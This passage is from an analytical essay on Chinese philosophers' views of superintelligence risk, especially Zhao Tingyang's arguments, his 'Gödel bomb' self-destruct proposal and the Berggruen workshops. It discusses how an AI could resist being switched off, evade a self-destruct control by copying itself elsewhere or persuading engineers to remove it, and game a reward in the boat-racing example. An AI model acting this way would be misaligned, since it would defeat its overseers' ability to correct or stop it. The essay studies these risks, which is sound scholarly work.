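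Zhai and Peng accept that people could create successors and even lose a war to them, but they deny that this would be a catastrophe. The comparison with earlier conquests is not very comforting, since those were often catastrophic for the conquered, and killing the losers is no better when the winners are called descendants.

Zhai and Peng also leave out a case. They treat conscious machines as our children and unconscious machines as our tools, but the imported argument is about an unconscious machine that is better than people at achieving its goals. By their own standard, such a machine displacing humanity would be the worst outcome, because humanity would leave only tools behind and no descendants.

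Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, also thought that humanity would change, but he wanted existing humans to change themselves. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), he acknowledged that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even exterminate people. He considered popular opinion contradictory because people deny that human nature must change and then despair at the prospect of AI. He argued that people improve their own intellectual powers as they build and upgrade AI, and that from now on they must consciously promote their own evolution. His proposal depends on humans keeping up with AI, which seems reasonable if AI improves slowly but unlikely in an intelligence explosion, because a human generation takes decades and a new version of a program may take days.

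### The argument from consciousness

The most common objection in these years was that a machine cannot threaten humanity unless it has a mind. Yu Hai, a Fudan sociologist with philosophical training, made it briefly in 文汇报 the day after the newspaper reported on the Shanghai discussion. He was responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had just predicted in Beijing that inorganic beings would eventually replace organic ones. Yu agreed with Harari that machines have intelligence without consciousness. But he thought the prediction assumed that the new beings would be conscious, and was worthless if they weren't. Machines have "no heart and no lungs", he said, so they might learn what people like but never why they like it.

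We can write out the general argument as follows:

1. To rule or destroy humanity, a machine would have to want something.
2. Only a being with consciousness, feelings or needs can want anything.
3. Computers have none of these, and perhaps never will.
4. So computers will not rule or destroy humanity.

In *人工智能威胁论* ("The AI threat thesis"), Li Shuai (2019), then a doctoral student in philosophy at Nankai University, argued that an AI would need emotional cognition to threaten human survival. Giving it this might require engineers to simulate a whole brain, which would lead to an "exponential explosion", in which the work multiplies beyond what anyone can do. At the Shanghai discussion, Wei predicted that deep learning, which uses many-layered artificial neural networks, would fail within a few years as a route to brain-like computing because it resembles the brain so little. Today's leading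 systems are still deep neural networks, and although they may not have emotions, they became highly capable without copying the brain.

Li also hedged. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if the odds are poor, because so much is at stake. Li thought that belief in an AI threat could be treated as a similar bet, and that the enormous harm if the threat came true justified some precautions. This concedes a lot, because if the stakes alone justify precautions, his argument about emotions makes little practical difference. But one can describe an enormous disaster for almost any technology, so Li still needed some reason to take AI more seriously than the rest.

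Yuan, whose Marxist argument about who uses AI appeared earlier, also denied that AI could become a ruler in its own right. His main concept was practice, the conscious activity by which people change the world and themselves. Practice requires purpose, creativity and self-awareness, all of which he thought AI lacked. It doesn't even have an animal's need for food and drink. He believed that people who fear being ruled by AI, including Zhao Tingyang, tacitly assume that AI is a kind of human being with greater powers.

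Yuan's argument about self-awareness drew on the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for matching strings of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of it. Yuan concluded that a computer is in the same position and that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go.

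Xu Yingjin, a philosopher of AI at Fudan, was more interested in why people believed in the threat. *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations in interpretation"), an article from the early 2020s, starts from the gap between what specialists and the public know about AI. Xu argued that films fill this gap, and that they follow the rules of drama and psychology. They give AI a human shape and abilities that real systems lack, which leaves audiences with needless hope and panic. Xu also credited films with making AI famous and indirectly helping it win commercial and official support.

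Xu's criticism works well against Jiang, who used the film *Lucy* to illustrate the rise from strong AI to superintelligence. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose arguments do not involve humanoid robots. Yudkowsky himself complained at length about people who imagine AI as a person. To answer them, Xu would need to show that systems with the relevant abilities are impossible or very distant, not just that current AI lacks the powers of film robots.

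### Why orthogonality does not need consciousness

Even if Yuan is right that AlphaGo did not know it was playing Go, that did not make it easier for Lee Sedol to beat. When he made a strong move, the program searched for a reply that would improve its chances of winning, and it usually found one. It had no desire to win, no ambition and no dislike of Lee, but it had a goal in the sense that matters to the orthogonality thesis, because it selected its moves by their effect on the result.

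Instrumental convergence implies that a program that chose actions in the world the way AlphaGo chose moves would tend to resist being switched off, even without any fear of death. AlphaGo could not resist because its model of the world contained only a board and stones. It was safe because it could represent and do so little, and a conscious AlphaGo with the same limits would have been equally safe.

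So the argument from consciousness fails at its second premise. If we reserve the word "want" for conscious beings, the first premise is false instead, because a machine can do harm without wanting anything in that sense. Denying machine consciousness does not affect the orthogonality thesis, which is about how goals and ability combine, not about experience. If anything, denying it removes one reason for hope, that a very intelligent machine would feel sympathy for us.

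Some writers who stressed the difference between machines and minds came close to saying this. A technology columnist in 环球时报 (2021) wrote that AI has "I can" but no "I want", and that its purpose must always come from a person. But the columnist also wrote that an advanced AI, once given an enemy, might use every available means to defeat or even eliminate it, as it does against an opponent in a board game. Bostrom thought even an innocent purpose, such as making paperclips, could have the same result. The columnist's advice never to give AI an enemy does not go far enough, because people can become obstacles to a goal that doesn't mention them.

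In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), Wang Yanyu (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, explicitly separated the question of whether AI is dangerous from whether it is conscious. Wang dismissed the idea of an AI that "awakens" and decides to control humanity as more philosophical than scientific, noting that brain science can't yet explain how consciousness arises. Wang was concerned about strong AI that could change its goals or form new ones and then act on them. Wang thought such AI would probably appear given enough time, and listed seven ways this could happen, including systems that rewrite their own algorithms.

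This is much closer to the imported argument, though Wang identifies a different source of danger. For Bostrom, a machine can be dangerous because it *keeps* the goal it was given. One of Wang's examples fits Bostrom's version better. OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to go round in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. It kept circling while its boat caught fire and hit other boats. The program was pursuing the score its designers had specified, not a new goal it had invented. The designers had wrongly assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

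Wang also drew on Liu Yidong, who introduced the concept of "ruin-causing knowledge" (*zhihui zhishi* 致毁知识) in 1999. Liu argued that AI could endanger humanity before it surpassed human intelligence in general, for instance by producing such knowledge. If he is right, catastrophic risk from AI does not depend on the first step of the imported argument. We would also have less time to prepare than we would expect if we watched only for superintelligence.

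The difference affects policy. At the Shanghai discussion, Wei proposed that scientists be allowed to simulate calculation, reasoning and memory, but that they stop before human consciousness. Lin objected that conscious robots were an important direction for research and that every country would invest in them. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, Wei drew the line in the wrong place, because his rule would permit an unconscious machine that could outplan its operators while forbidding a conscious one that might be harmless.

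### What the sceptics can still say

A sceptic can drop the claim about consciousness and argue instead that machines lack understanding. To resist being switched off, a machine must know that it is a machine, that it has operators and what they are likely to do next. It must also cope with situations that nobody described to it in advance. Yuan recounts how early rule-based AI got stuck on common sense in the 1970s, because spelling out one piece of common sense always required more of it. If machines can't get past this problem, they will remain excellent at narrow tasks and never become superintelligent. The sceptic can then accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject the first step of the argument.

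*基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思* gives a second reply, that believers in the singularity mistake automatic machines for autonomous ones. It argues that a program has goals only within the task its designers set and has no stake in anything beyond that task. This is a good reason to doubt that every capable system will try to survive, but it leaves open what happens when the task is broad, such as running a company or winning a war.

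Both replies are better than the argument from consciousness because they make claims about what machines will do, which we can check. Yuan wrote in 2021 that AI could not find a new way of doing something that its algorithm did not prescribe, and that it needed a new algorithm for each new setting. Later programs have contradicted both claims. In October 2022 Google DeepMind described in *Nature* a program called AlphaTensor, which had discovered better ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) of some sizes than any previously known. A single large language model can now translate, write computer programs and answer legal questions without a new algorithm for each.

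Later sceptics have conceded some points. Zhang Qingxiong (2025), a philosopher at Fudan, suggested in *从哲学角度探讨人工智能的理解问题和对人生的影响* ("A philosophical inquiry into AI's understanding and its influence on human life") that language models develop some ability to understand by working through the connections within texts. He still held that they mostly recombine what exists and can't establish new axioms or found an original system of knowledge. AlphaTensor is not a counterexample, since it searched within mathematics that people had already built. But a machine that used existing science to plan better than its operators would be dangerous even if it couldn't found a new science.

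Zhang also observed that when AI systems adjust their own settings, their original goal still strictly constrains them. He saw this as a limit on their intelligence, while for Bostrom it would be a reason to worry about whether people had chosen the right goal.

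## Zhao Tingyang on machine self-consciousness and superintelligence

The most common objection after AlphaGo was that a machine can't threaten humanity unless it has a mind. Zhao Tingyang of CASS agreed, but he was less reassured than the sceptics because he thought scientists might one day build a machine with a mind. He gave the fullest early Chinese argument that superintelligence endangers humanity.

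Zhao became known in political philosophy, mainly for reviving *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), a classical idea of a single inclusive world order. In 2018 he published an essay on the "near worries" and "distant concerns" of AI. The title plays on a saying in the *Analects* of Confucius, that people who give no thought to distant things will soon have worries close at hand. In 2019 the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* published his paper on how AI could become self-conscious. He published a short book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2022.

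Jeffrey Ding, a graduate student at Oxford, translated the 2018 essay into English the same year and devoted an issue of his newsletter to it. In *The Bostrom of China?*, he wrote that he had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, and that a professor of political philosophy then told him how influential Zhao was in China. He hoped the translation would dispel the "fiction" that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics. The title compares Zhao with Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ding worked.

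### The near worries

Ding lists four near-term worries in the essay: dilemmas for self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. Zhao distinguished the car dilemma from the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. One obvious difference is that the person at the switch chooses once, on the spot, while a carmaker has to choose a rule in advance for every crash.

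Zhao thought Marx had failed to foresee high technology, but he was not very worried about unemployment. He expected new jobs to replace the old, as they had after earlier technological revolutions. Jiang Xiaoyuan had already attacked this argument in Shanghai, and Zhao did not explain why AI would not take the new jobs too. He was more worried that people would lose the experience of work. If they no longer laboured or dealt with one another, they would have only entertainment left, and he expected them to find such a life empty.

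Zhao worried more about estrangement. He thought that if machines provided every service, people would stop needing each other and then lose interest in each other. He followed Confucius in defining humans by their relationships, so a person is human in more than the biological sense only if they recognise other people as human. By that definition, estrangement would make people less human as well as lonelier.

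He also feared that people would fight over the benefits. Some goods, such as power and status, are valuable only because few people have them, and he expected the same of longer life and enhanced intelligence. An enhanced class might then rule permanently, since its members would not die or make room for anyone else. Or the excluded majority might rebel and prefer mutual destruction to defeat. Zhao thought such wars could destroy humanity before any superintelligence did.

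### Why people would build it

Zhao uses a history of the modern idea of the self to explain why anyone would make a self-aware superintelligence despite the danger. In his account, medieval scholars studied nature to understand God, and found that the most remarkable thing in nature was the human being. Later philosophers made humans independent of God, and then of nature and history too. Zhao argues that once people believe they may decide for themselves what a human is, they will choose the version with the greatest powers, which leads almost inevitably to gene editing and AI.

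Zhao compares this ambition with the creation story. God gave humans free will and so gave up control of what they thought and did, but he could do so safely because he remained infinitely more powerful. People who create a free and self-aware machine would be creating something more powerful than themselves.

Zhao's historical account explains gene editing better than it explains AI. A company may build AI for profit, and a government may build it because it fears a rival, without either wanting to redefine humanity. Zhao partly allows for this when he warns that ethical criticism becomes powerless once capital, technology and political power combine.

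### From capacity to self-consciousness

In the abstract of his 2019 paper, Zhao wrote that the danger of AI "will come from its self-consciousness rather than its capacity". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Every useful machine is better than people at something, which is why people build it. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, can beat anyone at Go and threatens nobody.
2. People can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful it is.
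3. Humans are the most dangerous creatures on Earth, because free will and self-awareness make every evil deed possible for them.
4. A machine with self-awareness and far greater powers would be more dangerous still.
5. So AI becomes a mortal threat when it becomes self-aware, and not before.

The second premise is the weakest. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It had no self-awareness, yet it spread much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of machines before anyone could stop it. Zhao could reply that people regained control within days, but they did so because the program was simple, which means that capacity matters.

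The third premise has a different problem. It infers machine wickedness from human wickedness, which supports Yuan's complaint that Zhao imagines AI as a more powerful human. Elsewhere Zhao traces human evil to selfish desires and emotions. If desire is what makes humans dangerous, self-awareness alone would not make a machine dangerous in the same way.

Zhao did not expect machines to become self-aware just by getting better at their tasks. He distinguished a "technological upgrade", which improves what a thing does, from an "existential upgrade", which turns it into a higher kind of thing. Viruses, fish and reptiles have become almost perfect at what they do without becoming anything higher. He thought the same would be true of a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules, unless scientists deliberately gave it the power to reflect on itself. He called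 a machine with that power a "super-Turing machine".

He supported this with a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take a formal system S, meaning a set of axioms and rules for proving statements about whole numbers. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He could then construct a sentence that in effect refers to itself:

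G: "S contains no proof of G."

If S proves only true statements, it can't prove G, because G would then be false. So G is true, and S can't prove its negation either. Zhao interpreted this to mean that S reflected on itself only because Gödel forced it to from outside. He argued that, in the same way, no algorithm can change its own preset rules, however powerful it is.

The theorem doesn't support this. G is an ordinary sentence in the language of S, and Gödel's recipe for constructing it is mechanical, so a computer can write out the G of any such system from its axioms. S cannot prove G, but a machine using S can add G as a new axiom. Ordinary computers also store programs in the same kind of memory as data, so a program can rewrite itself. It can do this while the processor's basic rules stay the same, just as a person can have a change of heart while the laws of physics stay the same.

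The analogy with fish and reptiles also does little to support Zhao's argument. He reasonably calls the existential upgrade of a species an enigma, but it has happened at least once without a designer. Humans descend from animals that could not reflect as we do, and nobody implanted the ability in them.

Zhao also described "odd problems" that he thought would trap a Turing machine. A machine asked for the last digit of pi, for example, will calculate forever, whereas a person will set the question aside. But a finite proof shows that pi has no last digit, and a program that can find or look up that proof will stop. Zhao expected AI one day to answer even a question like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but he classed this as computation because humans had already put thought into it. Even if we call it computation, a machine that found a proof would be doing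 much of what Zhao thought only an open mind could do.

### A language of its own

Language would let a machine question its own rules. People can use a natural language to describe all of its own words and rules, as they do in dictionaries and grammars. Someone who can describe a rule can also ask whether it is a good one. In the 2019 abstract, Zhao argued that a machine with its own language, as powerful as a human one, could do anything it wanted.

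Zhao repeated the argument in the book. Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao* that, in Zhao's argument, such a machine could use its language to reinterpret and rebuild every program it runs on. Zhou welcomed the book as a fresh perspective and as an answer to the vague feeling that Chinese philosophy might struggle with questions about AI.

Zhao linked self-awareness so closely to language that he treated conversation as a test of it. He suggested that a machine that answered questions with the same level of thought as a human should count as a species capable of awareness and thinking. No machine seemed close when he wrote this. Today's language models can write programs and discuss their own instructions in fluent Chinese or English, so either they are already some way towards what he feared or conversation is a poor test. I would not conclude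 from their fluency that they have rewritten the rules they run on, since a model can describe a rule without being able to change it.

### Human values as a danger

Many engineers hope to make AI safe by giving it human values. Zhao thought this would make it more dangerous, because people's hostility to one another comes from their desires and values. He gave three objections:

- People's values conflict, so a machine that adopts one set will oppose the people who hold another.
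- A machine with emotions and values would join in human quarrels and make them worse.
- A self-aware superintelligence would put its own interests first. It would treat a moral code that served only humans as a kind of virus and delete it.

Zhao hopes that a superintelligence, if one ever appears, will have no desires, emotions or values. He compares such a mind to the Buddha nature and to the state the Daoist Zhuangzi describes as "I have lost myself". He illustrates this with the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, who fights the gods in heaven. The gods still consider him dangerous after imprisoning him under a mountain, and he stops being a threat only when he attains Buddhahood.

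This hope is hard to reconcile with the third objection. A machine that wants nothing has no interests to put first and no reason to delete anything, but it also has no reason to do anything else, so nobody would pay to build it. Once a machine has a task, it prefers some outcomes to others, and Zhao himself says that a machine with preferences would come to desire power in order to act on them.

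Zhao later used the argument against alignment. In a talk at Tsinghua University in June 2025, which the news site The Paper published in July, he warned that aligning AI with human nature and values risks "human species suicide" (English version reposted by the forum user nfultz, 2026). He argued that humans are selfish, greedy and cruel, and that a machine that imitates them may become dangerous too. In his view, AI starts out closer to natural goodness than people do because it has no selfish genes.

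The warning is somewhat persuasive for systems that learn from human writing, which covers revenge and domination as well as kindness. But alignment doesn't have to mean making a machine resemble people, just as a guide dog does what its owner needs without sharing the owner's ambitions. Lacking selfish genes also doesn't make a machine good, because a program that doesn't care about itself may not care about others either.

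### Abundant energy and the Gödel bomb

As Ding summarises it, the essay proposes three conditions for living safely with a superintelligence: almost unlimited energy, a self-destruct device, and a new world politics. The energy would come from very efficient solar power or nuclear fusion and is meant to ensure that humans and machines need not compete for resources.

Abundant energy would remove one motive for conflict, but only if the machine's needs have a limit, because more energy always helps with an open-ended goal. Fusion plants also release heat. The world now uses energy at about one six-thousandth of the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight. If fusion raised our energy use 600-fold, the waste heat would add about a tenth to what the planet absorbs, which would warm it by 6°C or more. Humans and machines could therefore compete over the climate even if they had all the energy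 they wanted.

The self-destruct device is the "Gödel bomb", which Zhao called a "Gödelian program detonator". It would work as follows:

1. Engineers build a self-destruct program into the machine.
2. If the machine tries to alter or delete any of its programming, the device destroys it.
3. If the machine tries to alter or delete the device itself, that also sets it off.
4. The device has a self-referring structure like Gödel's sentence, so that even a machine able to reflect on itself can't find a way round it.

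Gödel's theorem doesn't fully support the fourth step, because it limits what a system can prove, and deleting a piece of code doesn't require a proof. A machine could also leave its own program alone and write a better one on another computer, or persuade an engineer to remove the bomb. And modern AI systems learn by changing their own internal settings, so the bomb would have to distinguish forbidden changes from ordinary learning.

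Zhao never had much faith in the bomb. He called it a philosophical fancy that showed why AI needs an Achilles' heel, and he described two ways it could go wrong. A machine clever enough to reflect on itself might have an unforeseen ability to crack human programming. Or the machine might malfunction and become determined to destroy itself after people had come to depend on it completely. The bomb would then work as designed, which could throw civilisation back to pre-modern conditions. Zhao concluded that the only sure protection was to ban all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection.

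In September 2025 Yang wrote that the proposer of the Gödel bomb had abandoned it, and suggested instead that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends. Zhou reports that self-destruct mechanisms still appear in the 2022 book, so Zhao probably gave up the idea between 2022 and 2025, probably because of the two failures he had already described. Yang may only mean, however, that Zhao never relied on it. Zhao has not announced a replacement. In an endorsement published by Fudan's AI governance centre (CGAIG, *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026), he recommended Yang's 2026 book on superintelligence but warned that "all response strategies have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective".

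### Tianxia as a safety condition

A ban needs someone to enforce it, so Zhao returns to political philosophy. He starts from *shengsheng* (生生), a principle he finds in the *Book of Changes*, an ancient Chinese classic. It means roughly the continuing flourishing of life, and Zhao takes it to be the purpose of every human invention. He argues that an invention that could destroy humanity or civilisation defeats that purpose, so people should not develop it. He calls developing it anyway a gamble, and says no one may gamble with human existence.

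The rule is clear but sets no minimum probability of destruction. Almost any powerful technology could destroy civilisation under some circumstances, and Zhao admits that we can't predict which risks will prove intolerable.

He thinks states fail to follow such a rule because what is rational for each is not rational for all. Suppose two states are deciding whether to build a dangerous AI. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one builds it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build it, each gets 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building the AI whether or not the other does, so both build it and get 1 instead of 3.

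Zhao's remedy is a tianxia system with a global constitution and the power to enforce it. It has three main principles:

- **Internalisation.** The whole world becomes one political unit, so no state can push the costs of its actions onto outsiders.
- **Relational rationality.** Reducing the harm people do to each other comes before increasing anyone's own gains.
- **Confucian improvement.** A change counts as an improvement only if it makes everyone better off. Economists usually accept a weaker standard, the Pareto improvement, in which at least one person gains and nobody loses.

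If two people each have 5 units of some good, a change that leaves them with 9 and 5 is a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one. A change to 9 and 6 is both. The stronger Confucian standard would rule out a small class keeping all the benefits of AI, but it still allows large inequalities, such as a change to 100 and 6.

The prisoner's dilemma fits an arms race in useful but risky AI better than it fits the self-aware superintelligence Zhao fears most. If such a machine would overthrow its makers along with everyone else, the payoff for building it alone is much less than 4, and a state that accepted Zhao's argument would hold back even without a world government. A state that doesn't believe him, or that thinks the gamble worthwhile, is a harder problem. A global authority could stop it, but most such states would refuse to join one for the same reason.

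Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", though he emphasized policing more, while Zhao emphasizes changing how states reason about each other. Both proposals would create an authority powerful enough to be dangerous itself. This is a particular problem for Zhao, because he also fears a ruling group with permanent control of technology. He concedes that humans don't yet have the good politics his solution requires.

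### How far Zhao differs from Bostrom

The two men agree that superintelligence could end human control of the future, but they get there by different steps.

| Step | Bostrom | Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| What superintelligence is | Far beyond humans in nearly all important kinds of thinking | Beyond general AI in ability, and also self-conscious |
| How it could arise | Machines may improve machines | Scientists would have to give a machine the power of self-reflection |
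| What it would want | Almost any goal is possible | Its own interests would come first |
| Why it would seek power | Resources and survival help with almost any goal | It would need power to act on its preferences |
| Main remedy | Align it before it exists | Ban it, and keep human values out of it |

Bostrom doesn't mention consciousness at any step of his argument, and neither do Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne in their summary of the usual case in *AI Safety*. Zhao seems to disagree outright when he says AI without self-awareness will never be truly dangerous.

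How much they disagree depends on what Zhao means by self-consciousness. He could mean experience, so that there is something it is like to be the machine, or he could mean the ability to examine and change one's own rules. Nine months after Zhao's paper, Jiang Yi (2019) argued in the same journal that scientists and philosophers needed to separate consciousness from intelligence before they could know what they were arguing about.

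Zhao's texts mostly support the second meaning. He describes self-awareness as the ability to reflect rationally on one's own actions, values and thoughts. He would test for it through conversation, which measures a machine's behaviour rather than its feelings. He also thinks a superintelligence could be self-aware without any emotion. *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of artificial intelligence and its limits"), a paper that discusses his account, similarly identifies self-consciousness with a stage at which thinking can revise or even reject its own purpose.

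Some passages suggest that Zhao meant conscious experience as well as the power to revise rules. He says that a self-aware machine would have free will, and that scientists can't yet build one because they haven't solved the mystery of human consciousness. That reason would be strange if he meant only the power to revise rules, since engineers might provide that without solving the mystery. He probably thought that the experience and the ability come together, as they do in humans, and so didn't need to choose between them.

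If Zhao means the ability, much of the disagreement disappears. A machine that resists being switched off has to represent itself and its operators, and one that makes itself more intelligent has to work on its own design. Many of the machines that worry Bostrom would therefore count as self-conscious in Zhao's sense, whether or not they feel anything.

Zhao and Bostrom still disagree about goals. Zhao fears a machine that abandons the rules people gave it, while Bostrom fears one that keeps a badly chosen goal and pursues it too well. This difference matters for the Gödel bomb, because a machine that wanted only to make paperclips would have good reason to keep that goal. It could avoid setting off the bomb by leaving its program untouched, and still take everything people need.

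Zhao's claim that unreflective AI is never truly dangerous is too strong by his own standards. He thought that wars over enhanced life and intelligence might destroy humanity first, and those wars don't require a self-aware machine. He could reply that people would be the danger in that case, but capable technology would still have contributed to the deaths by giving people something to fight over.

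Zhao thought that AI could be an "ontological event". Yang and colleagues report that in 2022 he defined this as an event that begins a new problem and gives human life and thought a new starting point. In 2023 he changed the definition to any event powerful enough to transform the structure of civilisation and the way people exist, including the invention of a technology or a political institution. The later definition is broader, and AI could meet it without becoming self-conscious or harming anyone.

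In his book on AI, however, Zhao considered a darker event, the arrival of a superintelligence that upsets humanity's place as the subject of its own history. Zhou explains that this arrival is the "myth" of the title, and that the "elegy" is for what then happens to humanity. Zhao called the worst outcome "de-existence", but he thought that even under a superintelligence that protected them, people would lose their sovereignty and have nothing left to decide. Bostrom thought a superintelligence that reliably pursued what was good for people could be a success, whereas Zhao asked why anyone would want to create such a ruler.

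## Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist responses to existential risk

Zhao drew on Confucius, the *Book of Changes* and the Buddha when he argued that superintelligence endangers humanity. Song Bing, who edited a book he contributed to, thought the same traditions helped explain why China was fairly calm about superintelligence. She directs the China centre that the Berggruen Institute runs with Peking University, and from 2017 she invited philosophers and AI scientists to meet there.

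### The Berggruen workshops and their book

The meetings began on 27 December 2017 with a lecture by Chen Xiaoping, the roboticist behind the Chinese humanoid robot Jia Jia. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop*, Zhao asked in his reply whether people need AI to work for them or to think for them. He called weapons the most dangerous threat from AI, a more down-to-earth worry than the self-aware machine in the essay he published the following year.

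More than forty people attended a workshop on 17 and 18 March 2018, the first of a series according to the Berggruen Institute's *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics*. Luo Dingsheng of Peking University wanted nursing robots that would strengthen adult children's sense of responsibility for their parents. Tang Yiyuan, a fellow at Stanford, thought nobody could stop or reverse AI and that it might one day surpass human intelligence. He regretted that it was arriving while people and their civilisations were still imperfect, and suggested that human civilisation should develop faster.

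The workshop "When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers" took place in late March, probably in 2019, since the series had only started in March 2018 and the resulting book came out in March 2020. Sixteen scholars spoke. The Berggruen Institute's report *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* doesn't name them, but it lists biased algorithms, cyberattacks and the dominance of great powers among their worries. It also states as fact that AI cannot threaten humanity's existence for now. Bostrom could have agreed, because he was writing about later machines. But the scientists at the workshop thought digital ethics was the urgent task, whereas Bostrom wanted people to work out how to control superintelligence well before anyone could build it.

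CITIC Press published the book in Chinese with 17 contributors, whom the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* lists along with their chapters. Springer published an English edition in September 2021. According to the table of contents in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book*, only eight of the original contributors remain in that edition, and the ninth chapter is by Roger Ames, the China centre's academic director. Chen and the AI researcher Zeng Yi were left out, so English readers got mostly the philosophers' contributions.

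Several of those philosophers work outside China. Li Chenyang teaches in Singapore and Robin Wang in Los Angeles, and Ames and Stephen Angle are Americans who specialise in Chinese thought. The book is good evidence of what scholars can do with the three traditions, but much weaker evidence of what philosophers in China generally believe.

### What the contributors argued

*Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?* (Wang 2021) applies the Daoist idea of *ziran* (自然) to AI. *Ziran* means roughly "so of itself", the unforced way in which things happen, and Laozi treats it as the law that even the Dao, or Way, follows. As Di Toro explains, Wang thinks that people act most powerfully when they act with *ziran*, and that AI cannot grasp it. The flow of the Dao relies on *shen* (神), a spirit that can inhabit a human body. Wang still thinks AI could learn from Daoism to go beyond the binary logic of computing.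 To do so, it would need what she calls "yinyang intelligence", the ability to respond to forces that are not yet visible and adapt to the unexpected.

Wang's point may be that machines lack spirit, in which case it has the same weakness as the argument from consciousness. Or she may mean that machines cope badly with surprises, which would count against the first step of the imported argument. She left open whether machines could acquire yinyang intelligence. She returned to the contrast in *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (Wang 2026), quoting Laozi's line "The bright Dao appears dim" and writing that what is deepest does not look brilliant.

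Gai Fei, by contrast, points to some Daoist alchemists who wanted to leave the ordinary human body behind. An excerpt from *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a book on AI in China edited by Anna Greenspan, Bogna Konior and others, recounts Gai's argument (Big Think, 2025). These alchemists gave up eating plants and swallowed crystals and metals instead, hoping to acquire a metallic body that would never decay. Gai offers them as a counterexample to the common assumption that Daoists prefer whatever is organic. Several Tang dynasty emperors probably died of similar elixirs, so the alchemists' example is also a warning.

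Li Chenyang made the most alarming-sounding claim, that AI "means the end of humanity in an important sense". He meant that humans would lose their claim to be special, not that they would go extinct, much as Copernicus had moved them from the centre of the universe and Darwin had shown that they were not created separately. Li thought people would probably merge with their machines and should celebrate this, since the human essence they feared losing had never existed. In Yang's later vocabulary, Li was welcoming an ontological risk.

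He then asked how to make machines moral, and found two answers in early Confucianism:

- **Mencius** thought that people are born with a heart that cannot bear to see suffering. Anyone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm. A machine on this model would have a principle against hurting people that overrides all its tasks.
- **Xunzi** thought that people are bad by nature and become moral through training and social rules. A machine on this model would obey rules as a driverless car obeys traffic laws, and would otherwise pursue whatever goal people gave it.

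Li's description of the Xunzian machine is very close to the orthogonality thesis, though he treats the machine's indifference to what its goals are as convenient for many uses. The danger is that people write rules for situations they can foresee, while a more capable machine finds more ways of reaching its goal than they thought of. The Mencian machine looks safer, but Di Toro doubts that engineers could build it. In Chinese philosophy the heart-mind (*xin* 心) feels as well as thinks, and it belongs to a body. She asks whether a being that feels nothing could have empathy.

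Although the chapter is about how humans are not special, Li would combine the two models, so that a machine takes the good of humanity as its primary goal and follows rules based on that goal.

Gan Chunsong, a Confucian at Peking University, was more worried than Li. Di Toro describes a 2019 essay in which Gan starts from the saying that one studies in order to become a person. Pupils learn to restrain their desires through joy, frustration and their relationship with a teacher. If they leave the learning to AI, they may still get the answers, but education no longer serves its social purpose. Gan also feared that biotechnology would weaken ties of blood and the family roles built on them. These are serious harms by Confucian standards, but none involves extinction or even superintelligence.

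Chen contributed a chapter on uncertainty in AI to the Chinese edition. In his March 2018 talk, he had argued that AlphaGo contained no new cutting-edge technology. Its designers succeeded by giving up the older method, in which engineers write an exact model of a problem and calculate an approximate solution. Instead, they simplified, combined existing techniques on a large scale and experimented. Chen thought this approach offered new ways of dealing with technological risks as well as industrial problems. But engineers without an exact model learn what a system does by trying it, which isn't safe with a machine that might escape their control.

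### Song Bing's explanation

Song wrote in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, that there had been "much less panic in China than in the West" about existential risk, and she gave three reasons.

The first is non-anthropocentrism, the view that humans do not stand above everything else. In the *Book of Changes*, people live between heaven and earth and flourish by following nature. Buddhists regard humans as one kind of sentient being among many, all of which have the Buddha nature. Daoist teaching includes many immortals, so an AI could be one more being with greater powers than ours. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars had begun to think of AI systems as companions or friends.

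Song's second reason is that Chinese thinkers see change as the normal condition of the world. She quotes Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the *Book of Changes*: "There is no situation without a way out." Buddhists likewise teach that nothing we perceive is permanent. Her third reason is that all three traditions ask people to correct themselves first. She reports that many Chinese philosophers think that humans may be "the crux of the problem" and that people who lack ethical self-discipline won't create moral machines.

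While giving the first reason, Song mentions that many Chinese philosophers are "simply not convinced" that machine intelligence will exceed that of humans. This is a separate explanation, because how someone ranks humans among other beings doesn't determine whether they think superintelligence is possible or how soon they expect it.

### Does a humbler view of humans make AI less dangerous?

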